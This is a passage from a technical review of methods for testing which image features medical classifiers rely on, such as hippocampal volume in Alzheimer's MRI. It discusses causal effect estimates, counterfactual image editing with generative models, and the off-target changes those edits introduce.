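| Bathrooms and showers | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Estimates from the sampled pairs were always within about 0.06 of the true effect. Editing often found only about half of the effect, and once almost none of it. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but it may arise because the latent code of a red bar still contains some information about its colour, so the decoder draws a reddish bar even when set to draw a green one. The gap matters for medical use because testing the network on a particular patient requires editing that patient's scan. Both versions did well with coloured digits, however. In the most strongly biased set, the true effect was 0.094 and the estimates were 0.097 and 0.099.

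Goyal and colleagues also tested whether networks that distinguish women from men in photographs of faces use blonde hair. They did not know the true effect, so they compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, another generative model. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training images were blonde, the estimated effect was 0.52 with StarGAN, 0.59 with sampling and 0.51 with editing. This agreement is reassuring, although two generative models could make the same mistake.

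The researchers also propose two checks for when a feature's true effect is unknown. The first treats the class label as the feature. Changing the label should have a large effect on any reasonably accurate classifier, so a small estimate suggests that the generative model is too weak. With ten digits, the largest possible average change is 0.2, because changing a 3 into an 8, for example, can alter only two of the ten class scores by a full point. They measured 0.152. The second check adds a random feature unrelated to the digit. Changing this feature should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate can still be wrong after passing both.

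### When the other features follow along

These experiments favoured the method in a way that brain scans do not. A conditional VAE learns what images with a given feature value look like. If it learns this perfectly and receives only the feature value, its images with *C* = 1 are typical of real images with *C* = 1, including everything else that tends to accompany the feature. Subtracting the average outputs then gives the ordinary difference between the two groups, not the causal effect of setting the feature, which "do" denotes.

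The method worked in the bar experiment only because the model kept the class label fixed. The researchers had assigned the colours at random within each class, so when the model compared red horizontal bars with green ones, they differed only in colour.

Keeping the diagnosis fixed would not be enough for hippocampal volume, because patients with small hippocampi probably tend to have more advanced disease and wider ventricles. Suppose the two volumes have a correlation of −0.4 among patients, and a network's score depends only on ventricular volume, rising by 0.2 for each standard deviation. Asking the model for patients one standard deviation below the average hippocampal volume, instead of one above, would also widen the ventricles by 0.8 standard deviations. The score would rise by 0.16, even though the network doesn't use the hippocampus.

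Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this confounding and give the example of a model that adds cars to a street when asked to add bicycles. They believe that a VAE reduces the confounding but doesn't remove it completely.

Giving the model the correlated features as separate inputs should help. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) contains grids of generated brain images in which brain size varies along one axis and ventricular volume along the other, with the rest of the latent code held fixed. With such a model, a tester could explicitly keep ventricular volume constant. But this works only for features that someone has thought of and measured.

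### Two ranges of hippocampal volume

Hippocampal volume isn't simply present or absent. In *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher therefore extended CaCE to continuous features. They picked a low and a high value of each feature, generated a set of random images at each value with a conditional VAE, and compared the classifier's average outputs. They did this once with the 25th and 75th percentiles and once with the 5th and 95th:

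| Images | Feature | 25th to 75th percentile | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampi | Volume | 0.407 | 0.885 |
| Hippocampi | Aspect ratio | 0.076 | 0.221 |
| Hippocampi | Average brightness | 0.094 | 0.296 |
| Ellipses | Aspect ratio | 0.916 | 0.989 |
| Ellipses | Size | 0.315 | 0.470 |
| Ellipses | Horizontal position | 0.104 | 0.098 |
| Ellipses | Vertical position | 0.011 | 0.007 |

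Volume had by far the largest effect on the hippocampus networks over both ranges, which agrees with their loss of accuracy after collapse. But its score was 2.2 times as large over the wider range, although the networks had not changed. If the volumes follow a bell curve, the 5th to 95th percentile range spans 3.29 standard deviations, which is 2.4 times the 1.35 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A score of 0.407 therefore means that the output changed by 0.407, on average, when the volume changed across the range tested, not that volume accounts for 41% of the decision.

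Scores for different features are comparable only over similar ranges. Comparing brightness over the wide range (0.296) with volume over the narrow one (0.407) would wrongly suggest that they had similar effects. Even with matching percentiles, the comparison depends on how much each feature varies in the dataset. If everyone in the dataset had nearly the same hippocampal volume, both percentile ranges would be tiny, and so would the scores for volume.

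The ellipse results are harder to explain, because size scored up to 0.470 even though only aspect ratio determined the class. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because the conditional VAE didn't control the features well. An ellipse generated to be larger may also have been longer or rounder.

The networks might also have really responded to size, even though an ellipse's class doesn't depend on it. Size would then have caused some of their mistakes, and giving every ellipse the average size should have removed some of those mistakes and raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.854 to 0.812. This is some evidence against a real effect that large, although the collapse edit may itself lower accuracy.

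The same doubt applies to hippocampal brightness. Collapsing it lowered the networks' accuracy by only one percentage point, but brightness had an effect of 0.296 over the wide range. The networks may respond to brightness in a way that rarely changes the label. Or the brighter hippocampi that the VAE produced may also have been larger, and the networks responded to their size.

The researchers did not calculate CaCE for the cell nuclei because they consider it defined only for two-class classifiers. That seems too strict, since Goyal and colleagues had applied it to ten digits by averaging the absolute changes in the ten class scores.

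### Response curves

Instead of choosing two values, a tester can set the volume to many values and plot the average output at each. This *response curve* is

*r*(*v*) = E[*g*(*x*) | do(*f*(*x*) = *v*)]

where *f*(*x*) is again the hippocampal volume. The CaCE between any two volumes is the difference in height between two points on the curve, so the curve contains every such score at once.

Take two made-up networks with these average disease scores:

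| Hippocampal volume (mm³) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2,500 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3,500 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Changing hippocampal volume between 2,000 and 4,000 mm³ has an effect of 0.84 on each network's score. Changing it between 2,500 and 3,500 mm³ has an effect of 0.70 on network A's score and 0.42 on network B's. Network A applies something close to a cutoff at 3,000 mm³, while network B responds evenly over the whole range. This difference could matter a lot for a patient near 3,000 mm³, because a small error in the scan would change network A's score much more than network B's.

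A curve can also reveal an effect that a two-value score misses. If a network's disease score rose for both unusually small and unusually large hippocampi, setting the volume to its 5th and 95th percentiles might give the same average output, and the CaCE would be zero even though the network used the volume.

The collapse algorithm can already produce the necessary images. Collapsing every test scan to a baseline of 3,000 mm³ and averaging the outputs gives one point on the curve, and other baselines give the rest. Plotting each person's curve separately shows whether the average hides opposite responses, such as a smaller hippocampus raising some people's scores and lowering others'.

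The ends of the curve are less trustworthy than the middle because the generative model was trained on fewer examples there. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) generated three-dimensional outlines showing how the right hippocampus of individual people in UK Biobank might look if it were larger or smaller. Large changes produced spikes on the surface, although the intended effect on volume and shape was still clear. Editing can also create unusual combinations of features. A patient's scan edited to show a very large hippocampus still has that patient's wide ventricles, and the classifier's training data may not have included any such brain.

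### Searching for a deformation that changes the diagnosis

A *counterfactual image* is a real image altered to show how the same subject would look if something were different. With a response curve, the tester chooses what to change. In a search, the tester specifies the classifier output, and an algorithm looks for an alteration to the scan that produces it.

Peters, Lebrat and colleagues (2023), in *DBCE*, search for a smooth deformation of the scan. They place a three-dimensional grid of control points over the head, and the algorithm moves each point. Every voxel moves by a weighted average of the movements of the 64 nearest control points, so neighbouring voxels move by similar amounts and the tissue stretches or shrinks smoothly.

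Their classifier gives an output between −1 and 1, and the diagnosis depends on its sign. If *s* is the sign of the output for the original scan and *T*(*x*) is the deformed scan, the algorithm reduces

*s* · *g*(*T*(*x*)) + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂ + λ₃*R*₃

Making *s* · *g*(*T*(*x*)) smaller pushes the output towards the other diagnosis. The other terms, weighted by the λ's, penalize unwanted changes: *R*₁ penalizes folds and tears, *R*₂ large movements, and *R*₃ movement outside a chosen region, normally the brain. The algorithm repeatedly shifts the control points in the direction that reduces this sum fastest, and stops when the diagnosis changes. This took about 33 steps, or 8 seconds, for a scan of 256 × 256 × 256 voxels.

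The method needs neither a generative model nor extra training data. But unlike feature collapse, it needs the classifier's gradients, so it isn't suitable for a product that provides only the classifier's outputs.

Peters and colleagues tested a small convolutional network trained on ADNI scans. In one example, the deformation that changed the network's diagnosis from healthy to Alzheimer's disease altered the size of the ventricles and the thickness of the temporal cortex and the hippocampal region. Averaged over 235 patients, the changes were concentrated in the temporal lobes and around the ventricles, with little change in the frontal, parietal or occipital regions.

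This is stronger evidence than a heatmap in one respect, because the deformed scan changes the network's diagnosis. But several regions changed together, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The paper also doesn't report hippocampal volumes before and after the deformation. One could measure them, then test the feature the search suggested by applying only the part of the deformation around the hippocampus and recording how much the output changes.

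### Deforming one region at a time

Peters and colleagues tried something similar, restricting the deformation to one region of the FreeSurfer atlas at a time. They counted how often the algorithm could still change the diagnosis from healthy to Alzheimer's disease. To their surprise, few of the deformations succeeded. They infer that the network combines features from separate parts of the brain.

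That inference is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that several correlated cues can each help a little. But the network may still use the regions where the search failed. If shrinking the hippocampus moved the output from −0.8 to −0.1, the effect would be large, but the attempt would count as a failure because the sign didn't change. Reporting the change in output for each region would have been more informative than reporting only successes.

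The penalties could also cause failures. A small structure contains few control points, and it can't shrink much if the tissue around it has to stay where it is. The researchers note that the combination the search is meant to find, a badly shrunken hippocampus in an otherwise healthy brain, is unlike the training scans.

### The cheapest change

A search returns whichever permitted change has the lowest total penalty, which may not be the change the network responds to most strongly. Suppose a scan has a disease score of 0.30 and the search has to raise it to 0.50. Each 10% of hippocampal shrinkage raises the score by 0.10 and adds 2 units of penalty, while each 10% of ventricular widening raises it by 0.08 and adds 1 unit. Reaching 0.50 would take either 20% shrinkage, with a penalty of 4, or 25% widening, with a penalty of 2.5, so the search would return the widening.

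The search would therefore widen the ventricles and leave the hippocampus unchanged, although the network responds slightly more to a given percentage change in the hippocampus. So an unchanged hippocampus in a counterfactual image isn't evidence that the network ignores it.

The range of permitted changes also affects what the search can find. A smooth deformation moves tissue but can't make it brighter or darker in a new pattern. If the network relied partly on texture, DBCE would have to find some change in shape that also affected the output. Because the researchers confined the deformation to the brain, DBCE could not have revealed a network's reliance on the skull or scalp.

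In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) gave their networks grey-matter maps, in which each voxel holds the probability that grey matter is present. Their algorithm looked for a small, smooth mask of voxels where raising this probability towards 1 would change the diagnosis from Alzheimer's to healthy. The increase was meant to imitate restoring lost tissue. The algorithm made one mask for a whole group of patients, which was possible because registration had aligned their brains.

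The researchers trained five networks, one for each fold of a cross-validation. The networks' balanced accuracy on separate ADNI test scans ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. For every network, the five most heavily masked regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the strip of cortex next to the hippocampus. This looks like good evidence that all five networks used the hippocampal region.

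But a mask made for one network had little effect on another. When the researchers applied a mask to the network from a different fold, the average score for Alzheimer's disease was still 0.78. For networks trained on the same scans from different random starting weights, it was 0.82. Masks did transfer between datasets when the network was the same. A mask made with Australian scans from the AIBL study reduced the network's score on ADNI scans to below 0.001, and a mask made with ADNI scans did the same on AIBL scans.

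Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues conclude that networks with similar accuracy don't reliably learn to use the same regions. Another possibility is that each mask worked because of a peculiarity of its own network. Setting a patch of voxels to 1 marks everything there as definitely grey matter, including fluid and white matter, and no real scan looks like that. If the masks had restored hippocampal volume, they should have lowered the score of every network that used it.

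DBCE gave more consistent results. For four networks trained from different starting weights, the deformation maps had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical. However, similar maps can still have different effects, and Peters and colleagues did not report the more demanding test of whether a deformation made for one network changed another network's diagnosis.

### The same brain with Alzheimer's disease

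Generative models can produce more realistic counterfactual images than either of these searches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Counterfactual Generation for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, trained a diffusion model on ADNI scans labelled "Alzheimer's" or "cognitively normal". They transformed a healthy person's scan by generating a new one under the Alzheimer's label, while feeding in information from the original so that it resembled the same person. Compared with the originals, the generated scans had smaller hippocampi, larger ventricles and different contrast between grey and white matter.

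The researchers present maps of these differences as explanations of a classifier's decisions. But they trained the classifier separately, and it played no part in generating the images. The diffusion model learned from the scans and their labels that Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus. Replacing the classifier with one that responded only to the ventricles, or one with random weights, would not change the generated scans or the difference maps, so they can't be evidence about what any particular classifier uses.

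*Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) shows that a generative model can reproduce the brain volume differences associated with a disease. Real scans of people with alcohol use disorder differ from those of healthy people in the volumes of five brain regions, including the frontal and temporal lobes, but not in the occipital lobe. When the researchers generated a version of each healthy person's scan with the disorder, the volumes differed from the originals in the same pattern. They compared volume measurements, not the output of a diagnostic classifier.

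If a classifier's output changed when it was run on such images, it must be responding to something the generative model had altered. The test wouldn't identify which alteration mattered, because the model changes the hippocampus, the ventricles and the tissue contrast all at once.

*Imagining Alternatives* (2025) describes a model that generates brain scans from written descriptions, such as a cognitively normal brain or one with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained a separate classifier to check whether the generated scans matched the requested condition. It was 83.3% accurate on real held-out ADNI scans, and they treated any lower accuracy on generated scans as a fault in those scans. This is reasonable for testing a generative model, but in a test of the classifier, the same drop could mean that the images are correct and the classifier relies on something they don't reproduce.

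Liu and colleagues can adjust how strongly the diagnosis influences the image with a setting called the guidance scale. The scale doesn't measure anything in the brain, so varying it doesn't give a response curve from slightly ill to very ill. Even the direction of its effect is unclear, because they write that larger values produce bigger differences between the classes, but their measurements show the generated Alzheimer's scans moving closer to real healthy scans as the value rises from 1 to 6.

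### Measuring the heart in generated X-rays

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, used the classifier to help train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes a chest X-ray and a desired classifier score, and training penalises it if the classifier gives the new image a different score. They raised the desired score in ten steps to produce a series of X-rays that ran from a negative to a positive result.

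They compared this with CycleGAN, a method that translates normal X-rays into abnormal ones without consulting the classifier. CycleGAN's images were the most realistic by the paper's measure, but for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, only 43% of them changed the classifier's result decisively, compared with 91% for the classifier-guided method. For fluid around the lungs, the figures were 49% and 97%. More than half of the time, a realistic image of the disease lacked whatever would have changed this classifier's result decisively. Some of CycleGAN's images were identical to the originals, which would explain part of the gap.

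Singla and colleagues then measured each image's cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates cardiomegaly. The ratio rose when they altered images to change the classifier's result from negative to positive, and fell when they did the reverse (p of about 0.0001 or less in both directions). A similar score for fluid in the lower corners of the lungs also changed in the expected direction. They conclude that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features.

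Measuring the ratio is better than judging by eye whether the heart seems larger, but it doesn't quite establish the conclusion. The GAN learns what X-rays with a given classifier score usually look like, as well as how to obtain that score. Suppose the classifier responded only to some other sign that tends to accompany a large heart. X-rays with high scores would still show larger hearts on average, so a GAN that had learned to imitate them might enlarge the heart as well as add the sign. The penalties for changing the original image discourage such extra changes but may not prevent them.

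The p-values don't show how much the cardiothoracic ratio changed. Testing whether the classifier uses the ratio would require changing it and leaving the rest of the X-ray alone. Similarly, a smaller hippocampus in a classifier-guided counterfactual brain scan is a good reason to test hippocampal volume, but a different change that accompanied it could have moved the score.

### Changes built from the classifier's own explanations

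In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using generative models at all, because doing so means explaining one opaque network with another. Their method needs only the classifier and a collection of images that it classifies as positive.

Their software first finds the important pixels in each positive image. It covers parts of the image with a constant value, runs the classifier, and narrows the image down to a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the result positive. A stricter version also requires that covering these pixels in the original image makes the result negative.

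To change a negative image, the algorithm finds the most similar positive image and takes the brightness values of its important pixels. It places a small rectangle on the negative image and shifts the brightness inside it towards those values, running the classifier after each step. If the result stays negative, the algorithm tries a larger rectangle. The user can choose where the rectangle goes, and nothing outside it changes apart from some final smoothing.

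The researchers tested the method on a brain-tumour classifier, using 560 images with negative results, and on a skin-lesion classifier, using 277. With the stricter explanations, it changed 85% of the brain results while keeping the images close to the originals, and 67% of the skin results under a looser limit on how much the images could change. Competing methods using a GAN and a diffusion model also changed many results, but usually altered the images much more. The GAN tended to turn different scans into very similar ones.

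For a tumour, which is a bright patch in these scans, borrowing brightness values makes some sense. In a shrunken hippocampus, however, the important change is where the tissue ends. Confining the rectangle to the hippocampus would show whether *some* change in brightness there can alter the diagnosis, but that change need not have anything to do with volume. The altered patch may also be unlike anything in a real scan. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to find any small change that alters the result, including one that no disease could cause. Such changes are useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses but less useful for testing whether it uses hippocampal volume, because it may respond strongly to an artificial patch even if it would not respond to a realistic loss of tissue.

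## Whether the edited scan differs only in the intended feature

Every test that edits a scan compares the classifier's outputs on two versions of it, and the tester attributes the difference to the feature they meant to change. That is correct only if the edit changed nothing else that the classifier responds to. Any other change is called an *off-target change*. Testers can't reliably find these changes by looking at the scans, because networks can respond to differences that people can't see, such as the traces of a person's sex in a skull-stripped brain.

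### One edit, two features

Suppose a VAE describes each scan with only two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂. In the decoded scan, hippocampal volume is *z*₁ + 0.5*z*₂ and the size of the ventricles is *z*₂. Both are differences from the average, so 0 is typical. (Real hippocampi tend to be small when the ventricles are wide, so the 0.5 should really be negative, but the arithmetic is easier to follow this way.)

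One scan has the code (2, 2), which means a volume of 3 and a ventricle size of 2. A tester wants to lower the volume to 0 by moving the code against the volume's gradient, which is (1, 0.5) everywhere. Doing this for a time *t* lowers *z*₁ by *t*, *z*₂ by 0.5*t* and the volume by 1.25*t*. The volume reaches 0 at *t* = 2.4, where the code is (−0.4, 0.8).

The hippocampal volume is now right, but the ventricle size has fallen from 2 to 0.8. If a classifier's score is 0.5 plus a tenth of the ventricle size, the score drops from 0.70 to 0.58 even though it does not depend on the hippocampus. A tester who measured only the volume would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses hippocampal volume.

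This off-target change is as large as the correlation in the dataset predicts if the numbers in the code are independent and equally spread out, which VAE training encourages. In that case, people whose volumes differ by 3 have ventricle sizes that differ by 1.2 on average, which is how much the edit changed ventricle size. For features that are not weighted sums of the code, the match would be only approximate.

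Lowering only *z*₁, to −1, would have brought the volume to 0 and left the ventricles at 2. A tester can find this edit by removing the part of the gradient that would change the ventricles. But this requires a formula for ventricle size and for every other feature that should stay the same.

A control edit is another solution. The code (2.6, 0.8) has the original volume of 3 and the smaller ventricles, so it differs from (−0.4, 0.8) only in volume. The classifier gives both scans a score of 0.58, which correctly shows that volume has no effect.

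### Checking an edit without knowing the right answer

There is no correct scan to compare an edited one with, so researchers instead check for properties that any correct edit should have. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, took three such properties from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Write *e*(*x*, *v* → *v*′) for the scan that an editor returns when someone asks it to change the volume in scan *x* from *v* to *v*′. The checks are:

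- *Composition*: *e*(*x*, *v* → *v*) should equal *x*. Asking for the volume that the scan already has should change nothing.
- *Reversibility*: changing the volume to *v*′ and then back to *v* should return the original scan.
- *Effectiveness*: *f*(*e*(*x*, *v* → *v*′)) should equal *v*′. The edited scan should have the requested volume.

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) added two more criteria. *Minimality* means that the edited scan differs from the original only in the requested feature and whatever must change with it. *Realism* means that the edited scans, as a group, resemble real ones. The usual realism score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the distributions of a pretrained network's internal values for the two groups. The researchers left out reversibility because some changes can't be undone exactly.

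An editor can pass some of these checks and still be useless. Monteiro and colleagues asked several editors to turn one coloured handwritten digit into another:

| Editor | Composition error | Shows the requested digit |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the original image | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| VAE that draws a new image from a random code | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| Ordinary conditional VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% |

An editor that leaves every scan unchanged has perfect composition and reversibility. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point, and concludes that the scores show one editor is better than another only if it scores better on all three of composition, reversibility and effectiveness.

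Editing models that make the requested change more reliably often preserve the rest of the image less well. With photographs of faces, Monteiro and colleagues could choose how much of the original's latent code to keep. When they kept all 42 parts, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) for adding or removing a smile was 0.848, and the composition error (how much the image changes when no edit is requested) was 3.7. Keeping only 8 parts raised the F1 score to 0.933 but also raised the composition error to 20.9. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) explains that a model may fail to use the requested value because training mainly rewards reproducing images accurately, which the model can do without that value.

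In the hippocampus test, the classifier was run on scans that had been encoded and decoded but not edited. This was in effect a composition check, so it couldn't show whether an edit also changed other features.

### Who measures the edited scan

Testing effectiveness and minimality requires measuring features in the edited scan, and the measuring tool can be wrong. For this reason, *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) describes effectiveness as typically the hardest property to measure without bias. A tool trained on data in which two features are correlated may use one to measure the other. When Monteiro and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits whose colour usually indicated the digit, it correctly identified 90.7% of randomly coloured digits, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on randomly coloured digits. Using the weaker network hardly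 changed the ranking of the editors, but its errors could still matter to a tester who wants to know the size of an off-target change.

With feature collapse, the formula that guided the edit will always show that the edit worked, as it did for the voxel-by-voxel edits. A different program, preferably one that finds the hippocampus in another way, provides a much better check.

Correlations in the training data can cause errors in the editing model as well as in the measuring tool. The same researchers trained a VAE on digits whose colour closely followed the digit. When they used it to change only the digit, the colour was off by 10.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for a VAE trained on randomly coloured digits. They then gave 1% of the training digits a random colour and resampled the data so that these rare combinations appeared often enough to make digit and colour independent.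 This reduced the error to 2.3 points. Without the rare combinations, resampling helped much less.

Something similar should work for brain scans, by giving more weight to people with small hippocampi and narrow ventricles, or with large hippocampi and wide ventricles. But a dataset of a thousand scans may not contain enough of these people to train a generative model.

### Seven regions of the brain

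Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of these editors on whole brains in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*. They adapted six generative models, three related to VAEs and three GANs, to edit three-dimensional scans from ADNI. They used 4,578 scans of 1,511 people and kept 10% of the people for testing. Each model received seven volumes as inputs: the ventricles, the frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, the cingulate cortex and the insula. The researchers changed one volume at a time and measured all seven in the edited scan with SynthSeg, a segmentation network.

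The edited region usually ended up close to the requested volume. The errors in the other regions were much larger. These are the results for the temporal lobe and the ventricles, with volumes on a scale that should run from −1 to 1:

| Model | Error in temporal lobe after editing it | Error in temporal lobe after editing the ventricles | Error in ventricles after editing them | Error in ventricles after editing the temporal lobe |
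|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.016 | 0.403 | 0.028 | 0.451 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.052 | 0.420 | 0.082 | 0.461 |
| HA-GAN | 0.040 | 0.452 | 0.112 | 0.492 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that none of the models reliably preserves the regions that were meant to stay the same. If that is right, a classifier whose output changes when the temporal lobe is made smaller could easily be responding to changes in the ventricles.

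However, the off-target figures look doubtful. After edits to the frontal lobe, the error in the insula was around 7 for most of the models, but two values between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. The errors also hardly depend on the model. After ventricle edits, the temporal lobe's error was between 0.40 and 0.46 for all six models, although the hierarchical VAE reproduced unedited scans almost perfectly and the basic GAN did so very badly.

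Instead, the errors seem to depend on the sizes of the regions. They are largest for a small region after an edit to a big one, and tiny (about 0.03 to 0.11) between the parietal and temporal lobes, which have fairly similar volumes. This might happen if the researchers compared the volumes of different regions without putting them on a common scale. The table is therefore poor evidence of how large the off-target changes were.

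The paper's difference images, made by subtracting the original scan from the edited one, are better evidence of such changes. Enlarging the frontal lobe slightly altered the parietal lobe and the ventricles. Shrinking the parietal lobe enlarged the frontal lobe, and an edit to the insula shrank the neighboring cortex.

The hippocampus was not among the seven regions. The temporal lobe is the closest substitute, but it is far larger. An editor could produce the requested temporal lobe volume without changing the hippocampus.

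An editor may also work less well on people unlike those in its training data. On scans of people aged 12 to 28 from another study, the VAE's error for the ventricles rose from 0.028 to 0.488, while the hierarchical VAE's stayed at 0.082. So the editor that makes the requested changes most accurately in one hospital's patients may not be the best choice for another's.

### Edits that fall short

An editor can also change too little. Melistas and colleagues, working with two-dimensional ADNI slices, give an example in which three models were meant to shrink the ventricles. A hierarchical VAE did so, an ordinary VAE left them unchanged, and a GAN enlarged them. A tester using the ordinary VAE would have found that ventricle size had no effect on any classifier, even one that relied only on ventricle size.

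*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the shortfall. The study took brain slices at three levels from 91 people in ADNI and set the target ventricle volume at the 95th percentile. It used the same generative model to edit the slices in two ways. *Inversion* runs the model backwards to turn the scan into noise, then forwards with the new ventricle volume. The *inversion-free* method takes the difference between the model's predictions for the old and new volumes at each step and shifts the scan directly by that difference.

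The "difference" in this table is LPIPS, a score of how different two images look to a pretrained network, where 0 means identical:

| Result | Inversion | Inversion-free |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Average increase in volume (mm³) | 41,459 | 23,634 |
| Difference from original with no edit | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Difference from original after the edit (median) | 0.149 | 0.062 |
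| Difference from original after undoing the edit | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable images | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

According to the paper's text, inversion delivers about twice the requested change. But in the table, it delivered about 1.75 times as much change as the inversion-free method, and neither method delivered the full change requested.

When an edit changes ventricle volume by less than requested, the classifier seems less sensitive than it is. If the inversion-free edit raised a disease score by 0.10, the full requested change might have raised it by about 0.21, assuming that the score rises steadily with ventricle size. Plotting the classifier's output against the volume measured in the edited scan, instead of the volume requested, corrects this problem if the measurements are good.

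Inversion produced more of the intended change in the ventricles but also damaged the images more. After the researchers undid the edit, the images differed from the originals much more than the edited images had, so the errors must have accumulated. The inversion-free images stayed closer to the originals partly because the method changed the ventricles less. Their median difference from the originals was less than half that of the inversion images, but only about a quarter lower per cubic millimetre of ventricular change.

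LPIPS also can't show where in the brain the unwanted differences are. An edit that enlarged the ventricles and slightly shrank the hippocampus might score better than one that changed the contrast of the whole slice, although the shrunken hippocampus would be worse for this kind of test. The paper reports an "instrument floor" of 2,066 mm³ for its measurement of ventricle volume, presumably the smallest change it can reliably detect. Alzheimer's disease typically removes about 750 mm³ from a hippocampus, so testing hippocampal edits would require a much finer measurement.

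In the same paper, a model trained on faces gave similar outputs for many different people. Neither of the paper's main measures detected this failure, because the outputs had the requested attribute and their LPIPS distance from the originals was about what one would expect from a proper edit. Only comparing the outputs with each other revealed it.

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports better results. On ADNI slices, it scored best on effectiveness and minimality among the methods compared. In its sample images, the changes are concentrated around the ventricles, and the rest of the brain still looks like the same person's. But ventricles are among the easiest structures to edit cleanly because they are large, dark and sharply bounded.

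### Moving the boundary first

Most of these models receive the volume as a number and must infer what to change in the image. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model*, the study of alcohol use disorder, specifies the change explicitly. SynthSeg first labels each region in the original scan, producing a mask that shows which voxels belong to it. The software then edits the mask, and a diffusion model renders a scan to match.

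To enlarge a region of the cortex by 200 voxels, the software ranks the fluid voxels along the region's outer border by how close SynthSeg came to labelling them as cortex, and adds the top 200 to the region. To shrink the region, it takes the cortex voxels along that border that are most likely to be fluid and turns them into fluid. The border with the white matter doesn't move, because the researchers assume that small changes in the cortex affect the neighbouring fluid and not the white matter.

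The researchers compared healthy people's real scans with generated versions showing the disorder. With the masks, the results were as expected in all six regions, but without them this was true only of the occipital lobe, where no change was expected.

This approach seems promising for the hippocampus because a tester could choose which part of the boundary to move and what should fill the space, and leave every other mask unchanged. The study did not try this. It changed the diagnosis, which altered several regions at once. The diffusion model received the new diagnosis as well as the new masks, so it could have made other changes that fit the disorder.

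The study also tested realism by showing three experts 50 real and 50 generated scans. They classified only 46% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. But the model generated these scans from random noise, without masks or a requested diagnosis, so the result doesn't apply directly to edited scans. A scan can also look real even if its ventricles are wrong for the test.

### Realistic edits and isolated edits

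An editor that produces typical scans tends to also change features correlated with hippocampal volume. An editor that changes only the hippocampus avoids this but may produce scans unlike any in the classifier's training data. Researchers who work with tabular data have debated the same tradeoff for years.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to changing one feature in isolation. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. The apparent importance of pregnancy then depends partly on the model's predictions for these unrealistic records.

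They demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had the same weight. When all ten features were independent, shuffling ranked those five as equally important. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. This happened with both random forests and neural networks. Linear regression kept the right order because it also models the outcome as a weighted sum, so its predictions stayed accurate beyond the data it was fitted to.

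Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data from a simpler simulation, in which the outcome depended on one feature and a second feature was only correlated with the first. The networks' predictions varied far more for combinations of the two features that were missing from the data, and shuffling creates many such combinations. These erratic predictions can make the irrelevant feature seem important.

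In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) agree that unrestricted shuffling is flawed for this reason and propose several restricted alternatives.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of explanation methods that replace random pixels with black. If a classifier labels images with many black pixels as "dog", this will affect the explanation of a real photograph of a dog. The paper also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who could manipulate the explanations of a model's ordinary predictions by altering its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

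One response is to keep every input realistic. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) does this for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to how the prediction changes as features become known in different orders. Its method fills in the unknown features with values that fit the known ones, rather than with arbitrary values.

However, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) finds that explanations that keep the inputs realistic depend too heavily on the input distribution and can be misleading. With the classifier that responds only to ventricles, for example, a method given a small hippocampus fills in wide ventricles. This changes the score, and the method attributes the change to the hippocampus.

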